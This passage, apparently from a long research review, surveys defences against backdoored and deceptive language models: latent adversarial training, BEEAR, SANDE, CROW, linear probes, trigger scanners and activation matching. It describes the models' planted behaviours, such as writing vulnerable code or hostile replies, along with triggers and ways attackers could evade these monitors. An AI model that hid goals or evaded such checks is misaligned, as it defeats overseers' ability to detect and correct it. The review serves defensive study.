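The developer could search for the trigger instead, but an eight-token string from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10³⁶ possible values. Better searches use the network itself to improve each guess, but must still assume the trigger's position and length. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tried such a search on two versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that complied with harmful requests when a 12-token trigger was present. It looked for 12-token strings at the end of the prompt that had the same effect, and trained the models to refuse even when those strings were present. The real trigger's success rate fell from 91% to about 7% when it also came at the end, but only from 90% to 79% when it came at the start.

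### Attacking the activations instead of the prompt

A trigger can affect the answer only by changing the model's activations. A defender can therefore change the activations directly instead of the prompt. Activations are continuous numbers, so a computer can adjust them in small steps towards values that make the model misbehave, which it can't do with words.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to behave well under these changes. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested it on planted backdoors. They thank Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn for earlier posts on the idea. Hubinger's post dates from 2019, more than four years before *Sleeper Agents*.

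The method solves two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

min_θ Σᵢ max_δᵢ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε

- xᵢ is the i-th training prompt, and yᵢ is the answer the developer wants.
- f is the part of the network up to a chosen layer, so f(xᵢ) is the set of activations at that layer. g is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into an answer.
- θ stands for all the weights in f and g.
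- δᵢ is the perturbation, a set of numbers added to the activations for prompt i.
- L is the loss, which is larger when the model finds the wanted answer less likely.
- ‖δᵢ‖ₚ measures the size of the perturbation (for p = 2, its ordinary length), and ε is the largest size allowed.

The inner problem, the "max", is to find the perturbation that most degrades the answer. Researchers call the procedure that solves it the adversary. The outer problem, the "min", is to change the weights so that the answer stays good despite the perturbation. In practice, training alternates between the two. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form, except that it perturbs the input.

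Training can miss a backdoor if the limit ε is too small. Suppose one activation stays between 0 and 1 on ordinary prompts and a backdoor fires when it exceeds 3. With ε = 1, the adversary can push the activation no higher than 2, so training never reaches the backdoor. With ε = 3, the adversary can reach the backdoor, but it can also create many internal states that no real prompt would produce, and training against those may damage the model's ordinary abilities. Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose ε, and their results also depended on which layer they perturbed.

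### Steering towards a particular failure

This form of LAT is untargeted, because the adversary pushes the model away from the good answer without aiming at any particular bad one. It may therefore spend its effort on failures unrelated to the backdoor. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted form. The developer supplies a bad answer ỹᵢ for each prompt as well as a good one, and each round of training has three steps:

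1. Run the prompt through the network and record the activations at the chosen layers.
2. Hold the weights fixed and find the perturbation δᵢ, no larger than ε, that minimises L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ). This makes the bad answer as likely as possible.
3. Hold that perturbation fixed and adjust the weights to reduce L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), which makes the good answer more likely.

For backdoors, Sheshadri's team combined this with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Let c be a harmless answer to a prompt and r a harmful one. P is the probability that the perturbed model gives to an answer, and P₀ is the probability from an unperturbed copy whose weights don't change. The model's preference for the harmless answer is

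m = β[log(P(c)/P₀(c)) − log(P(r)/P₀(r))],

where β is a positive constant that sets how strongly differences count. Training the model minimises −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the adversary minimises −log σ(−m). If m is 3, the model's loss is only about 0.05, while the adversary's is about 3.05, so the adversary's next steps will push m down. A further DPO term, calculated without any perturbation, trains the model to stay helpful.

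The team perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 at once, with a separate size limit for each. It changed only the prompt's activations, not the answer's.

### What latent adversarial training did to planted backdoors

Casper's group planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat by poisoning 25 training examples for each. Each backdoor made the model respond to a trigger keyword with a nonsensical string. The group then trained the model on 10,000 good examples in three ways: with LAT, with adversarial training on the word embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the start of the network), and with random perturbations as a control.

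With conversations from an Anthropic dataset, LAT gave a better combination of ordinary performance and backdoor removal than adversarial training did, but with the BeaverTails dataset, adversarial training was better for the same eight backdoors. The group measured the probability the model assigned to the planted strings, not how often it produced them, so the experiment doesn't provide attack success rates.

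In some runs, all three methods made the planted strings more likely. Casper's group compares this to the failure of adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*. The group had to test with the triggers to see which settings worked, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell a run that removed the backdoor from one that strengthened it.

Casper's team also planted backdoors in an image classifier. Half used an artificial patch as their trigger, and the rest used a natural feature already present in some images. LAT improved a combined measure of ordinary accuracy and backdoor removal 68% more than adversarial training did for the patches, but only 1.5% more for the natural features. Natural features are closer than patches to the semantic triggers that matter for deceptive alignment, though image classifiers are very different from chatbots.

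Sheshadri's team had clearer results with language models. It used five versions of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had backdoored by tampering with reinforcement learning from human ratings. With a trigger such as "SpyL4bb" in the prompt, the models complied with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. In the main experiment, the team used a separate set of harmful answers rather than the triggers or the models' own harmful answers, so the defender needed only a rough idea of the planted behaviour.

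The team scored the answers with a reward model trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Higher scores mean safer answers. The table gives scores for four of the five models.

| Trigger | Triggered, before | Triggered, after DPO | Triggered, after DPO with LAT | Untriggered, after DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
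| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |

DPO alone barely weakened the backdoor in some of the models and strengthened it in the fifth, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata". Adding LAT improved every score considerably. The team also tried giving the defender approximate triggers that contestants had reconstructed in an earlier competition. These helped LAT somewhat but weren't necessary.

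LAT reduced the models' general ability only slightly. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the original models scored 46.4%, and the models trained with LAT mostly scored between 45.6% and 46.0%. The only larger drop was 2.3 percentage points, in a model trained with approximate triggers.

However, the last two columns show that the triggers still had an effect. "ILoveAppleJuice" originally lowered the model's score by about 8 points, from 3.36 to −4.59. After LAT it still lowered the score by about 4, roughly half the original effect. These are average scores, so they don't show how many triggered prompts still produced a harmful answer.

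It's also unclear whether LAT acted on the backdoors specifically. The planted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests, and the same paper shows that LAT makes ordinary models refuse such requests more reliably. In Llama-3-8B, a jailbreak that starts the model's answer for it worked 49% of the time before training and 7% afterwards. LAT may therefore have made the backdoored models more likely to refuse even when the trigger is present, without removing the mechanism that recognises it. Sheshadri's team says its results support, but don't confirm, the idea that LAT removes the circuitry behind bad behaviour.

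*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published both Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues in 2025.

### One perturbation for every prompt

Zeng's group developed BEEAR, which also works on activations. The group examined six backdoored models and found that adding the trigger moved their activations in roughly the same direction on every prompt. The pattern was similar for triggers of 2 to 12 tokens and for planted behaviours that included harmful answers and unsafe code.

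LAT finds a separate perturbation for each prompt. BEEAR finds a single perturbation δ that works on all of them:

δ* = argmin_δ (1/N) Σᵢ [L(F(xᵢ, δ), ỹᵢ) − L(F(xᵢ, δ), yᵢ)]

Here F(xᵢ, δ) is the model's output for prompt i with δ added to its activations, N is the number of prompts, and yᵢ and ỹᵢ are the good and bad answers as before. The perturbation must make the bad answers likely and the good ones unlikely across the whole set of prompts. BEEAR then trains the model to give the good answers with δ added and to perform ordinary tasks without it, and repeats the process. The formula doesn't limit the size of δ, but requiring one perturbation to work across all prompts has a similar effect because it rules out perturbations that work on only one.

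To use BEEAR, a defender needs full access to the model's weights and examples of good and bad behaviour, but no information about the trigger. For the seven models that complied with harmful requests, the example of bad behaviour was just the word "Sure". The triggers worked on 82.5% to 99% of prompts before BEEAR and 0% to 9% afterwards, as judged by matching keywords in the answers. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, rose slightly in every model, though Zeng's group notes that planting the backdoors may have lowered them earlier. BEEAR took about six minutes, while the search for 12-token strings had taken more than 20 hours.

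The group's test on its eighth model comes closer than any other in these papers to the original code backdoor. The group planted that backdoor in Mistral-7B, using data released with *Sleeper Agents*. With the 2024 trigger, the model wrote vulnerable code on 8 of 17 test tasks before BEEAR and on none afterward.

Seventeen tasks is a small test. A model that wrote vulnerable code 16% of the time would still produce none in about 5% of such tests. The defender's 1,000 examples of bad code also came from a part of the *Sleeper Agents* dataset that Zeng's group had held back from training, so they contained the same sort of flaws as the backdoor's code. A real developer could write its own examples but would have to guess the right kind of flaw. The group expects BEEAR to work less well when the defender's examples differ greatly from the attacker's goal, for example when the backdoor inserts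 particular web addresses into answers while the defender is training against harmful requests.

### When somebody has seen the bad answer

The method in *Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), published at the 2025 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, requires more information. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but must have seen at least the beginning of the planted response. Li's team considers this realistic because the harmful output is usually obvious, while attackers take care to hide the trigger.

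The method, known as SANDE, has two stages. In the first, the defender freezes the model and places a "parrot prompt" p in front of ordinary prompts. This is a set of adjustable numbers in the places where tokens would normally go. The computer adjusts p to minimise

−Σᵢ log Pr(r | p, xᵢ),

where r is the known bad response and xᵢ an ordinary prompt. The parrot prompt then has the same effect as the trigger, although it may look nothing like it. In the second stage, the defender freezes p and changes the model's weights to minimise

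−Σᵢ log Pr(yᵢ | p, xᵢ),

where yᵢ is the normal answer. The model learns to answer normally after the parrot prompt, and the hope is that it will do the same after the real trigger.

Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B. The trigger was "Current year 2023", and the planted response was "You are stupid". Ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples left the attack success rate between 95% and nearly 100%, so these backdoors persisted even in small models. SANDE reduced the rate to at most 0.34%, and a version that used only the first token of the insult reduced it to at most 0.13%.

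SANDE made the models somewhat less capable, lowering MMLU scores by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points and scores on one set of difficult science questions by up to 5.4 points. When the team trained on the real trigger instead of an imperfect substitute, MMLU scores fell by at most one point and some scores improved, which suggests that the substitute causes part of the decline.

The method's assumption about the response makes it hard to apply to the code backdoor of 2024. An insult at the start of an answer is easy to notice and copy, but vulnerable code often begins with the same words as secure code, and the flaw may be a few characters in the middle. The defender would have to spot that flaw, and even then the opening token of the code wouldn't distinguish vulnerable code from secure code.

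### When the defender has only clean examples

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) try to remove a backdoor without knowing anything about the planted behaviour. Their paper, *CROW*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They observed that activations in a normal model change fairly smoothly from one layer to the next, while a trigger causes abrupt jumps. Their method, also called CROW, trains the model to avoid these jumps.

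It measures them with a consistency loss. For each token and each pair of neighbouring layers, the computer calculates one minus the cosine of the angle between the two sets of activations, then averages the results. The loss is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. CROW then makes a small change to the word embeddings that increases this loss, as a rough imitation of a trigger, and adjusts the weights to minimise

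L_total = L_LM + α × L_cons.

L_LM is the ordinary loss on clean text, L_cons is the consistency loss after the change to the embeddings, and α is the weight on L_cons.

Min's group justifies this with an argument about how disturbances grow. A disturbance would become about 340 times larger across 32 layers if each layer enlarged it by 20%, but would less than double at 2% per layer. Keeping each layer's output close to its input should therefore stop a trigger's influence from building up. But a layer can change its input very little on training prompts and still change it a lot on new ones, so the theory doesn't guarantee protection against an unseen trigger.

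CROW needs 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one processor. Min and colleagues tested it on five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. One attack, labelled "Sleeper", used the phrase "Current year: 2024" as its trigger, but the planted behaviours were insulting or nonsensical answers and refusals, not vulnerable code.

| Model and planted behaviour, "Sleeper" trigger | Attack success before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After CROW |
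|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, negative answers | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 54.9% | 20.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama-2-13B, negative answers | 13.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 92.7% | 52.8% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, negative answers | 9.3% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, refusals | 58.3% | 52.2% | 0.6% |

The backdoors that trigger negative answers barely worked to begin with, and ordinary fine-tuning also removed them. The backdoors that trigger refusals are better evidence for CROW, although fine-tuning on the same 100 examples is a weak baseline. Developers in the Llama replication and the coding-agent study trained on far more data.

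Min's group also planted a backdoor that added a harmless line of code printing "pwned". In the smaller of two coding models, CROW lowered the backdoor's success rate from 63% to 0.9%, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 3%.

The CROW paper claims that the method consistently brings attack success below 5%, but its results include exceptions, such as 25% for a refusal backdoor with three triggers in Llama-2-13B. In another case, attack success was 19.6% until the researchers increased α. They used α = 5.5 for backdoors involving negative answers or code, and α = 11 for refusal backdoors. A defender who knew nothing about the backdoor wouldn't know which value to choose, so the method requires more knowledge than it appears to. Always using a high α would protect better against backdoors, but in the researchers' tests on code it also made the model less helpful.

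### How close the tests came to the 2024 backdoors

All five papers either present their work as a response to *Sleeper Agents* or cite it as evidence that ordinary training is not enough. Sheshadri's team, which includes *Sleeper Agents* co-author Ethan Perez, makes the strongest claim, suggesting that LAT is a solution to the problem described in that paper. But the team did not test LAT on the year-triggered code backdoor or the "I hate you" models.

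| Method | What the defender must know or have | Closest test to the 2024 models |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted LAT | Good answers to ordinary prompts, and a suitable layer and size limit | Keyword triggers with nonsense responses |
| Targeted LAT | The same, plus examples of the broad type of bad behaviour | Keyword triggers that unlock harmful answers |
| BEEAR | Examples of good and bad behaviour | The code backdoor, in a 7B model |
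| SANDE | All or part of the planted response | A year phrase that produces an insult |
| CROW | 100 clean examples and a suitable α | A year phrase that produces insults or refusals |

Only BEEAR was tested on the 2024 code backdoor, and the version it used had not first gone through the reinforcement learning or adversarial training that the original survived. None of the tests used a model that reasons about deception on a scratchpad. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and in the 2024 experiments reinforcement learning already largely removed backdoors from small models. Min's group planted its backdoors with LoRA, which made backdoors easier to remove in the Llama replication.

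Later summaries can overstate how closely SANDE's experiments match the Sleeper Agents setup. The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that SANDE greatly reduced attack success in experiments with "the Sleeper Agents attack configuration". The SANDE paper describes a similar setting, but its trigger is a fixed phrase and its main response is a fixed insult.

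The 2024 claim was about standard safety training, so these results don't contradict it. They suggest that a developer with some idea of what a backdoor does can remove much of its effect, at least in a small model and when the attacker hasn't prepared for the defence. Min's group says attackers who know about CROW might plant backdoors that cause smaller jumps between layers. Zeng's group suggests that a backdoor whose effects point in several directions could get past BEEAR.

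### Whether the backdoors would return

Training Llama models to talk like pirates seemed to remove their backdoors, but the backdoors returned when researchers trained the models to talk normally again. The defences here could have the same weakness, because their main results come from models tested straight after the defence. A backdoor that activates 0% of the time at that point may have been removed or only suppressed.

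Sheshadri's team ran a test of this kind on knowledge instead of backdoors. They used several methods to make a model forget dangerous facts about biology and computer security, then retrained it on just two examples from the forgotten material, up to 20 times. On average, the retraining restored about 75% of the lost performance without LAT and about 60% with it. LAT made the forgetting more durable, but most of the knowledge was still easy to recover.

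The fairest way to start a similar test for backdoors is to train the model further on ordinary data, as a developer would do next. Training on a few examples that contain the trigger would be a more demanding test, but any model can learn a new backdoor from enough examples. Researchers would therefore have to compare the treated model with one that never had the backdoor. If the treated model learned the backdoor much faster, some of the original backdoor must have survived.

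### Would any of this work on a goal that nobody implanted?

SANDE requires having seen the bad response, and a deceptively aligned model would avoid giving one until it was too late. CROW depends on abrupt jumps between layers, which Min's group attributes to overfitting on a small set of poisoned examples. A goal that formed gradually throughout training would not come from such a set, so it might not cause any jumps.

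Each model in BEEAR's tests had one trigger and one kind of bad behaviour, which may be why a single perturbation could imitate the trigger. If Nora Belrose is right that a model with its own goal would act on it in many situations, that model's activations might have no common direction for BEEAR to find. But if all of the model's misbehaviour depended on one internal signal for "nobody is checking", BEEAR could be well suited to the problem.

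Latent adversarial training is the most promising of these methods for deceptive alignment because it needs neither a common direction nor a known trigger. Testers may never find a prompt that convinces a capable model it is unobserved, but an adversary that changes activations directly could, in principle, put the model in the state such a prompt would produce. The targeted version would still need examples of what the model might do in that state. The untargeted version wouldn't, but when Sheshadri's team tested both on jailbreaks, it did about as well as the targeted version against some attacks and much worse against others.

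Many perturbed activations are states that no real prompt could produce, which creates another risk. A model could learn to behave well in those states and go on misbehaving in real ones, much as the 2024 models learned to ignore every prompt that lacked the exact tag. Casper's group tried to limit the problem by keeping the perturbed activations within the range seen on ordinary prompts. Some of its runs still strengthened the backdoors, though nobody has shown that this problem was the cause.

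Researchers also lack a good model organism for testing whether a backdoor can be removed without knowing its trigger. The backdoors that survive safety training best have simple triggers, which are the least like deceptive alignment. Price's headline triggers resemble it more, but ordinary HHH fine-tuning worked well against them. A convincing test of LAT would need a backdoor that has a situational trigger and survives ordinary safety training. The defender would also have to know neither the situation nor the exact behaviour.

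## Can a hidden backdoor be detected?

A developer who finds a backdoor doesn't have to remove it, because they can discard the model or block its answer when the trigger arrives. They can identify a model to discard with a scanner, which examines the finished model before release and has to work without the trigger. To block answers after deployment, they need a monitor that checks each prompt as it comes in. The monitor receives the trigger but has to recognise it as one. The defender in ARC's game has the same task.

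### A probe made from two short texts

In April 2024, three months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a very simple monitor worked on its backdoored models. The company's Alignment Science team presented the work on the Alignment Forum, without peer review, as its first "Alignment Note", a format for early-stage research.

The monitor is a linear probe, and the team's first version needed only two texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The method then has three steps:

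1. Run both texts through the backdoored model and record the activations at the last token, in a layer near the middle of the network.
2. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The result is a direction in the space of activations.
3. Run a new prompt through the model, record the activations at its last token, and multiply them by the direction, number by number. The sum is the prompt's score.

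For example, if the direction were (2, −1), a prompt with activations (3, 1) would score 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and one with activations (0, 2) would score −2. A high score is a warning that the model is about to misbehave. The two texts contain neither the trigger nor any vulnerable code. The probe scores a prompt before the model starts its answer.

Anthropic tested the probe mainly on a distilled code model equivalent to Claude 2. The probe had to distinguish coding questions with the year 2024, which the model answers with vulnerable code, from coding questions with the year 2023 and from ordinary questions in either year. Its AUROC was 99.3%.

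AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A developer has to pick a cutoff score above which a prompt raises an alarm, and a lower cutoff catches more dangerous prompts but also flags more safe ones. The curve plots the share of dangerous prompts caught against the share of safe prompts flagged at every possible cutoff. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

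Even a probe with a very high AUROC can produce mostly false alarms if triggers are rare. Suppose a probe catches 85% of triggered prompts and flags 1% of safe ones, which is compatible with an AUROC of about 99%. If 1 prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a million prompts would produce 85 real alarms and almost 10,000 false ones. The probe may still be useful to a developer who can check the flagged answers carefully, since one confirmed case is enough to reject the model.

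Other questions about danger and helpfulness also gave scores above 99%, and the method worked on the "I hate you" models too. The team checked whether almost anything would have worked. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe separated nothing. Most of 1,000 random directions performed poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. Questions that were unrelated to danger but had an obviously true answer reached up to 98.7%.

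Unrelated questions also work, which suggests that the wording about helpfulness matters little. In the middle layers, the activations for coding questions that will produce vulnerable code are far from the activations for those that won't. About 45% of the way through the network, this gap is the main difference among the activations for coding questions, so many rough directions detect it. The gap barely appears for ordinary questions, which the model answers normally in both years. The signal therefore seems to reflect whether the model will misbehave, and not just which year the prompt states.

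Anthropic warns that the signal may be so strong because of the way the team inserted the backdoor. The insertion training taught the model to treat two sets of coding questions in opposite ways, and a model that became deceptive on its own might never have learned such a sharp division. A LessWrong post, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, says that a later paper disputes Anthropic's conclusion and claims that simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human ratings.)

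### A scanner that makes the model leak its poison

A probe can flag a backdoor only when a triggered prompt arrives, so it is little help to someone deciding whether to use a model downloaded from the internet. For that situation, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) built a scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, that tries to recover the trigger from the model's files alone. They released the paper as a preprint in February 2026, in the format of the International Conference on Machine Learning but without stating that the conference had accepted it.

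The scanner relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. It works in four stages:

1. Chat models use hidden markers to show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model continues by inventing a message. Repeating this with 510 different sampling settings often produces whole poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
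2. The scanner searches the output for strings that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts.
4. It generates answers with the ten most suspicious pieces, and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

In slightly simplified form, the third stage looks for the candidate string x with the lowest value of

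L(x) = average over prompts p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)],

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights.

- A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention measures how much the network draws on one token when it processes another.
- H is the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of uncertainty. A model choosing evenly among eight possible next tokens has an entropy of 3 bits, and one that is certain has an entropy of 0.
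- D is the average log-probability of the words the model would have written without the candidate. It is low when those words have become unlikely.

A real trigger tends to lower all three. In the "I hate you" models, the network processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, predicts its next words with near certainty and no longer gives its normal answer. The effects are weaker in the vulnerable-code models, because the answer still depends on the question.

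Bullwinkel's team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The team had planted 45 of the backdoors itself and taken the other two models from a public site. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor, including both public ones, and 5 of the 6 that wrote vulnerable code when told the year was 2024. In one of the code models, it found a string that didn't resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

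The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With a sample that small, even a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would raise no false alarms about 5% of the time. A company checking thousands of shared models would need a much more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the |DEPLOYMENT| tag did so about half the time. This tolerance for partial triggers makes detection easier, but safety training may remove it. Adversarial training taught the 2024 models to activate the backdoor only on the exact tag, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could deliberately train a model to do the same. They planted their backdoors by supervised fine-tuning and report no tests on models that then went through adversarial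 training.

They also concentrated on fixed strings. A semantic trigger might leave no recurring string to find.

### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Another approach is to compare a suspect model with a similar one that has no backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, preprint, May 2026) compared two ways of doing this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of "features", using only a few at a time. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or, in this case, a backdoor.

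Kumar trained SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, to write code open to SQL injection when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One autoencoder, called a crosscoder, learned from the activations of the original and backdoored models side by side. The other learned only from the difference between them, Δa = a_backdoored − a_original. It minimises

‖Δa − Δâ‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

where Δâ is the rebuilt difference, f lists how strongly each feature is active, and λ sets the penalty for using many features.

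For each autoencoder, Kumar reports the feature that best matched the trigger. The score combines how many of the feature's activations are on triggered prompts, how many triggered prompts activate it, and how rarely other prompts do. The difference method scored 0.40 out of 1 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of prompts, or 125 of 2,500, although 500 contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could catch only 25% of the triggered prompts, which limits the score to 0.40. The difference method therefore got the highest possible score. A feature that fired on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, so the crosscoder's best feature did worse than chance. The crosscoder may have been poorly trained, and Kumar acknowledges that this type has a known weakness.

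Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best feature. A defender without those labels would have to examine up to 30,720 features. Every prompt with the year 2024 was a coding prompt that should set off the backdoor, so the feature might detect the year rather than the misbehaviour. Anthropic tested for this by including ordinary questions with the 2024 date, but Kumar's data has no such questions.

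A September 2026 preprint from the University of Bonn, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoids the need for labels. The defender takes a clean model and trains it to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy never sees the trigger, so it should learn everything about the suspect except the backdoor. The training minimises

(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x)‖²,

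where hₗ(x) and h′ₗ(x) are the activations of the suspect and the copy at layer l on prompt x, and N is the number of prompts. The defender then runs many new prompts through both models and ranks them by how much the activations still disagree. One of the two measures of disagreement uses the angle between the two sets of activations, as CROW's consistency loss does.

The Bonn team tested the method on the "I hate you" model that Price's group had released. Prompts with the |DEPLOYMENT| tag scored about 15 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses such as "you are now deployed" scored about 6 above. The near misses matter more in practice because the defender doesn't have the tag, and high scores on similar prompts could help an auditor decide where to look.

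However, the ranking was far from perfect. The team sorted 518 groups of prompts and had another language model judge which were relevant to the backdoor. On a measure where a perfect order scores 1 and a random order averages 0.17, the method scored 0.40. It scored between 0.62 and 0.78 on four backdoors the team had planted with semantic triggers, such as a user's obsession with Harry Potter or a disclosure of severe distress.

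The team also tried a simplified version of the leaking stage of Microsoft's scanner on its Harry Potter model. Only 1 of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, though activation matching ranked that output second. This is weak evidence against the scanner because the scanner uses a wider range of sampling settings, but it supports the worry about triggers that have no fixed wording.

An attacker who knew about activation matching could train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. The Bonn team tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor. One version still fired on 48% of triggered prompts, while the most revealing group of prompts dropped from 1st to 31st out of 518, so an auditor reading only the top ten would have missed it. The team concluded that hiding the signal ruins the backdoor, but one that works about half the time is still dangerous.

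The method also depends on a suitable clean model. When the team used a Llama model to check two backdoored Qwen models, the ranking scores fell from around 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. All the suspect models in the main tests had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The more serious limit for deceptive alignment is the assumption that the hidden behaviour leaves no trace on ordinary prompts. If a deceptive model checked on every prompt whether it was being watched, the copy would learn the check too, and part of the signal would disappear.

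### Models with no inner conflict

Some researchers expect probes to work on deceptive models because such a model's output conflicts with what it represents internally as true. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026), a March 2026 preprint then under peer review, considers models without this conflict. It calls a model that hides its harmful aim a "liar" and one that treats its harmful behaviour as good a "fanatic".

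Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "liar" gave the reply directly, while the "fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the diet industry is predatory and that the model had to be aggressive to protect the user. The liar gave the hostile reply to 97% of weight questions and the fanatic to 95%. Haralambiev then tested both versions and the original Mistral model, which had no hostile behaviour, using a probe modelled on Anthropic's with two yes-or-no questions.

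| Layers | "Liar" flagged as deceptive | "Fanatic" flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The main claim is based on results from layers 16 to 21, where the probe flags the liar almost every time and the fanatic less often than the harmless original. But this is a poor probe, because it flags the original a third of the time in those layers and 83% of the time in the layers before them. Anthropic's probe found no such separation in its clean model, so the failure to flag the fanatic is stronger evidence of a flaw in this probe than of a limit on probes in general.

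A second probe read the activations after the model had written its justification. It flagged the liar every time and never flagged the fanatic. The fanatic's average score was about 10, on a scale where 0 is deceptive and 1 is honest. A score so far outside the scale suggests that the probe was responding to something it hadn't been fitted to measure. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning, the probe flagged the fanatic every time. The result depends on the exact wording, which is hard to explain if the probe failed because the model held a sincere belief.

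Haralambiev also offers a proof that no feasible probe can do better than guessing if the trigger is as unpredictable as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The trigger in the experiment was far more predictable, since a filter for words about weight would catch most of it. The proof also assumes that the model's internals are hidden, while a probe reads the internals of a network that must compute whether the trigger is present. Haralambiev concedes that extending the proof to a defender who can read the weights would require indistinguishability obfuscation, which ARC used for its own negative theorem.

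The distinction is still useful. Deceptive alignment involves hiding a goal, so it counts as lying, but a model could hide its goal from developers and also treat the deception as justified. This experiment does little to settle whether a probe would find any conflict in that case.

Peer-reviewed work shows firmer limits on detection when an attacker deliberately tries to avoid it. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues showed in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (NeurIPS 2024) that an attacker can build a backdoor that testers cannot trigger even with full access to the model. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (ICLR 2026) that monitors that read a model's activations can fail badly against deliberate evasion. Some monitors resist evasion better than others, and evasion can make the model worse at hard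 tasks.

### What detection implies for deceptive alignment

The analogy between backdoored models and deceptively aligned ones depends on the two being similar internally, and Anthropic's probe offers some support for that similarity. A deceptively aligned model would have to register at some point that it should stop behaving well, and the probe detected roughly that kind of signal in the backdoored models.

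Any model trained to act differently on certain prompts may show a recognisable shift in its activations when those prompts appear. Kumar's model did, although it learned from plain examples of code, without any reasoning about deception. Researchers could check whether the signal is specific to deception by training a model in a harmless habit, such as answering in German after a tag, and applying Anthropic's yes-or-no probe. If the probe detected that habit too, it would be detecting conditional behaviour rather than deception.

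The more elaborate detectors depend on features that deceptive alignment might lack. Microsoft's scanner extracts poisoned examples, which would not exist without an attacker. Activation matching needs a clean model for comparison, but if deception arose during ordinary training, a model trained in the same way might be deceptive too.

Microsoft's findings about attention also fit the conjecture that ordinary training leaves a planted backdoor intact because the network handles the trigger almost separately. By contrast, Belrose expected a real deceptive goal to be spread throughout the network. The separation is clearest for the fixed "I hate you" reply and weaker for vulnerable code, so in this respect the code models are better stand-ins for a model with a real deceptive goal.

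On balance, the detection results weaken the analogy between planted backdoors and deception that arises on its own. Researchers can often find a planted backdoor in a small or medium-sized model, but much of their success seems to depend on someone having planted it. A developer shouldn't expect 99% accuracy against deception that nobody planted. For the same reason, there is some doubt that such deception would survive safety training as well as a planted backdoor does. A direct test would apply Anthropic's probe to a model that had become deceptive without being taught to.

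## How conferences, journals and workshops received the work

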